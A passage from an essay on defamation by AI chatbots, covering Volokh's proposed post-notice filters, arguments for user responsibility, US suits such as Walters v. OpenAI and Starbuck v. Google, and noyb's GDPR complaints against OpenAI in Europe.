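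In American defamation law, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A private person can sometimes win by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, together with actual harm. Volokh thinks an AI company will hardly ever know in advance that its program will defame a particular person, so it will not normally have actual malice when the falsehood first appears.

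A notice changes this. Volokh uses the example of a man he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot invented a federal prosecution and press quotations. Suppose R.R. writes to the company and points out that the quotations do not appear in the publications named and that no record of a prosecution exists. The company can check this with a few searches. It then knows that its program is generating a particular falsehood, and Volokh argues that if it lets the program continue, it is publishing the falsehood knowingly or recklessly.

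Volokh compares the company to a newspaper reporter who calls R.R. before publishing and hears that the story is wrong. A reporter who ignored this and printed the story would show reckless disregard. He also compares it to a bookshop, which doesn't have to read every book it sells but can be liable once it learns that a particular book contains a libel.

Volokh proposes filtering the claim after the model has written its answer. The company would write the software once, have it check answers against a table of assertions known to be false, and add an entry after each valid notice. His argument covers statements for which the company can find no source. He would not make the company investigate a genuine dispute, such as when a credible newspaper has made an accusation that its subject denies.

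Volokh concedes that this filter would sometimes block answers that mention R.R. without accusing him and miss answers that make the accusation in slightly different words. He thinks a reasonable effort is enough, and that a company claiming it can't manage even that should have to prove it. Because OpenAI had advertised a model that scored near the top tenth on the bar exam, he thinks the company could probably check an answer for one man's name next to an embezzlement conviction.

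He also expected that few people would deliberately get around such a filter, and that those who did would know not to trust the result. That seems right for people who do it on purpose, but an employer who uses software built on the API, or who describes R.R. without naming him, may get around the filter without knowing it exists.

Volokh's argument depends on the chatbot repeating the falsehood. If the prosecution appeared in only one answer, R.R.'s notice would have no later publication to apply to. If the chatbot accused him of fraud before the notice and perjury afterwards, the company could reply that it had never known about the perjury claim. A repeated falsehood gives its victim a much stronger case than a varying one, even if both do the same damage. R.R. could argue that the company knew from the first notice that its model was falsely accusing him of crimes, but then he would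 be asking for a filter that blocks any accusation against him, which is close to blocking his name.

Volokh thinks that reasonable steps after a notice should be enough to protect a company from liability for knowing defamation. This may also encourage name filters, because a company that wants this protection cheaply may prefer to block the whole name than to build a filter that has to recognise the accusation in every wording.

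### The case for holding the user responsible

Mike Masnick of Techdirt holds users responsible if they publish a chatbot's output without checking it. A chatbot's answer normally goes to one person, who can verify it before telling anyone else. Volokh himself considers a version of this argument perhaps the strongest one against liability. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, he describes AI output as a tentative first attempt at research that is valuable even if it contains errors. A company that risked a lawsuit over every error might stop answering questions about people, and users would lose the correct answers too.

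The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends a similar division of responsibility (AEI, 2025). If a journalist repeats a chatbot's libel in an article, the person it harms is more likely to win against the newspaper than against the AI company. The institute considers this good policy because it rewards AI companies for warning users and working to reduce errors. In *Defamation by AI*, the media lawyer Marc Fuller (2026) expects plaintiffs to notice the difference and warns of a possible "explosion of claims" against people who republish invented output. He adds that even a successful defence can be expensive.

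This works reasonably well for published articles, because the person harmed can read them and sue the publisher. It fails when the user publishes nothing. If an employer rejects an applicant because of a made-up conviction, the applicant does not know whom to blame. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, Volokh gives hiring as an example of how a single answer can do substantial harm. He also cites the Restatement, an American legal treatise, on the "known tendency" of people to repeat discreditable things about their neighbours. Murray, the Utah man who says Google's AI accused him of sex crimes, alleges that the story spread through his town this way, and it would be hard to sue everyone who repeated it.

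Warning users is also less useful against repeated falsehoods than against varying ones. A careful user who asks about someone twice will become suspicious if the answers describe different criminal convictions, but may take the second answer as confirmation if both describe the same one.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American court to decide such a case in full ruled for OpenAI. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand, used ChatGPT to summarise a press release and a legal complaint by the Second Amendment Foundation, a group that supports gun ownership. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the foundation's lawsuit did not involve or mention the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT nevertheless wrote that he had been accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money.

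Riehl did not publish the claim. In the headings of its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), OpenAI called the output "obviously erroneous" and said Riehl "immediately" verified that it was a mistake. Walters sued anyway, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial.

OpenAI won on three grounds, the first being that the output had no defamatory meaning in context. The court asked whether a reasonable reader would have been misled and whether Riehl had believed the claim. The judge said ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives false information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Riehl admitted he had not believed the claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

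The second ground was that OpenAI was not at fault. ABA Journal reports that the judge found neither negligence nor actual malice. Walters had argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. But Adams explains in the Starbuck opinion that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false. The third ground was damages. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says that it showed Walters could not recover any, and that the judge adopted all its arguments.

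The case is poor evidence about whether ChatGPT repeats falsehoods about a person. Riehl asked for a summary more than once, but he is the only person known to have received the claim. Repeated requests by one user on one day do not show what ChatGPT would have written for other users. OpenAI won without having to prove that the claim was a one-off.

The judgment leaves Volokh's argument largely unaffected, because he is concerned with what a company does after it learns of a falsehood, and Walters could not show that OpenAI knew of this one before ChatGPT generated it. The finding on meaning is a greater obstacle to his argument. If a court requires proof that the reader believed the claim, the company is not liable when a user checks the claim and disbelieves it, and the person accused has to find another user who believed it.

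### Suits over claims that continued after a notice

Later cases come closer to the situation Volokh described. Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, alleging that false output had continued after Google's executives and lawyers knew about it. Volokh thought this might be enough to show actual malice by the company, though not by the AI (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

Adams refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026. The judge noted that Delaware, unlike Georgia in Walters's case, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Google's disclaimers were not enough to dismiss the suit either, because the court did not yet know which warnings Google had shown to whom. To argue actual malice, Starbuck relied mainly on letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over appeared after those dates.

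The list of 22 statements is unusually detailed evidence of what a plaintiff says a chatbot wrote after a notice. The claim that Starbuck took part in the attack on the US Capitol appears four times, on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August. Nine other entries are accusations of sexual misconduct, which vary in detail and involve people including a minor, women in the music industry and performers in adult films. The remaining entries include a shooting, a false claim of military service and an accusation by a nanny. A filter on the Capitol claim would have stopped only four of the 22 statements, while a filter on all accusations of sexual misconduct would have stopped more if the software could recognise them.

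The list contains only false output, so it can't be used to work out how often the falsehoods repeat. Five of the statements are dated 14 August, and some of those may have come from the same conversation. Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to making false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. That number is very weak evidence, because the chatbot could easily have made it up. Adams accepted it only because a judge at this stage asks whether an allegation is possible, not probable.

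The judge did not know what the letters of July and August contained, but thought they might have identified the same 22 statements. If so, Google's AI must have been making those claims before the letters arrived. If the lawyers obtain the letters and Google's records, they may be able to show which falsehoods recurred. Volokh suggested in 2023 that plaintiffs could demand a company's search logs to find other users who received the same claim. Such logs could also show how many answers did not contain the falsehood, a number missing from nearly every reported case.

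Keene's allegations fit the idea of a repeated falsehood better. He complained in May 2025 about the claim that he was serving life in prison, and he alleges that it appeared again in a Google AI Overview on 15 June 2026. Other statements on his list are closer to the truth. For example, he objects to "drug-dealing kingpin", although he did once deal drugs. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports that Google told a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact. In Keene's case, Bot Mutiny reports, the court found in September that it was disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, and let part of the suit proceed.

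The Volokh Conspiracy's June 2026 count of nine American suits is still the highest known, although others may have sued. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a page that collects Volokh's posts on the subject, adds that a federal court sent a business's suit against Google back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed a deadline. The business is evidently the solar installer Wolf River. Eight of the suits had reached these stages:

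| Suit | Latest known stage |
|---|---|
| Battle v. Microsoft | In arbitration since October 2024 |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Settled, August 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google | Back in Minnesota state court |
| Starbuck v. Google | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Part allowed to proceed, September 2026; new complaint, October 2026 |
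| Grybniak v. Google | Reported as new, June 2026 |
| Grybniak v. X | Reported as new, June 2026 |

No court has held the company liable in any of them. The law firm Benesch wrote in *When ChatGPT Lies* (June 2026) that the early plaintiffs were struggling and that people harmed by a chatbot might have little recourse. Later rulings for Starbuck and Keene were better for plaintiffs, but they only let the two men try to prove their allegations. Both men are also treated as public figures in their cases. A private plaintiff might only have to prove negligence, an easier standard, but would still need to know about the false claim and pay a lawyer.

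### Two complaints under European law

Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It lets people complain to a public authority without first proving that anyone believed a falsehood or lost money because of it. noyb has filed two such complaints about ChatGPT.

The first complaint, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. noyb did not name the complainant, but its chairman, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, confirmed that it was him, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). He is the complainant mentioned earlier, whose data OpenAI said it could not correct. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the company could only block certain prompts. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation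 that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research".

Schrems had thus passed four of the five steps. His date of birth was easy to prove, he had reached the company, and he ran an organisation of data-protection lawyers. Still, the complaint has moved slowly. noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement in May 2024. In June, OpenAI sent Schrems a reply that noyb considered incomplete. In September, the Austrian authority decided that it could not handle the case alone because OpenAI's main European establishment is in Ireland. By January 2025, a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission had the case. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending two years and five months after filing.

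noyb filed the second complaint, for Holmen, with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025. ChatGPT had told him that he was serving 21 years for killing two sons and trying to kill a third, as Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) recounts. He does have three sons, which made the story more frightening. noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company in the hope that Norway would keep the case, but the Irish commission became the lead authority here too. noyb's page on the Holmen case lists no step after 30 June 2025, and the complaint was still pending in late November 2026.

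By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reports that the change followed an update, and that noyb attributed it to ChatGPT now searching the web when asked about a person. Holmen and noyb still worry that the model itself retains the false story, which is possible because retrieval can hide a learned error without removing it. noyb therefore wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. So far, Holmen seems to be protected by a change OpenAI made for all its users, not by a decision on his complaint.

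Most people in his position would not have had noyb's support. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that enforcing these rights is often too complicated and expensive for individuals. The organisation filed 21 new complaints on all subjects that year while working on 460 pending ones, and it chooses cases that affect many people and that it expects to win. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board made it harder for national authorities to reject such cases, though this didn't give noyb more lawyers to bring them. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* describes how the board overruled Belgium's authority, which had dismissed a complaint because noyb, not the individual it represented, was plainly behind it.

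The authorities rarely impose penalties, and only 1.3 per cent of cases end in a fine, according to noyb's analysis. A person who wants a correction may not care whether the company is fined, though. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the best-known penalty against OpenAI, Italy's €15 million fine, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The forum knows of no other fine in Europe over generative AI.

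A European court can sometimes act faster. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that the Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible for AI summaries that falsely linked two local publishers to scams, and issued a temporary injunction barring it from spreading the claims. Such an injunction is meant to stop the falsehood from being repeated, whereas Keene is suing for money. But the two publishers were medium-sized businesses that could find the false answers and go to court. Hood gave up mainly because of the cost. A private person depends on OpenAI's goodwill if their country has neither affordable courts nor a data-protection authority that can press the company.
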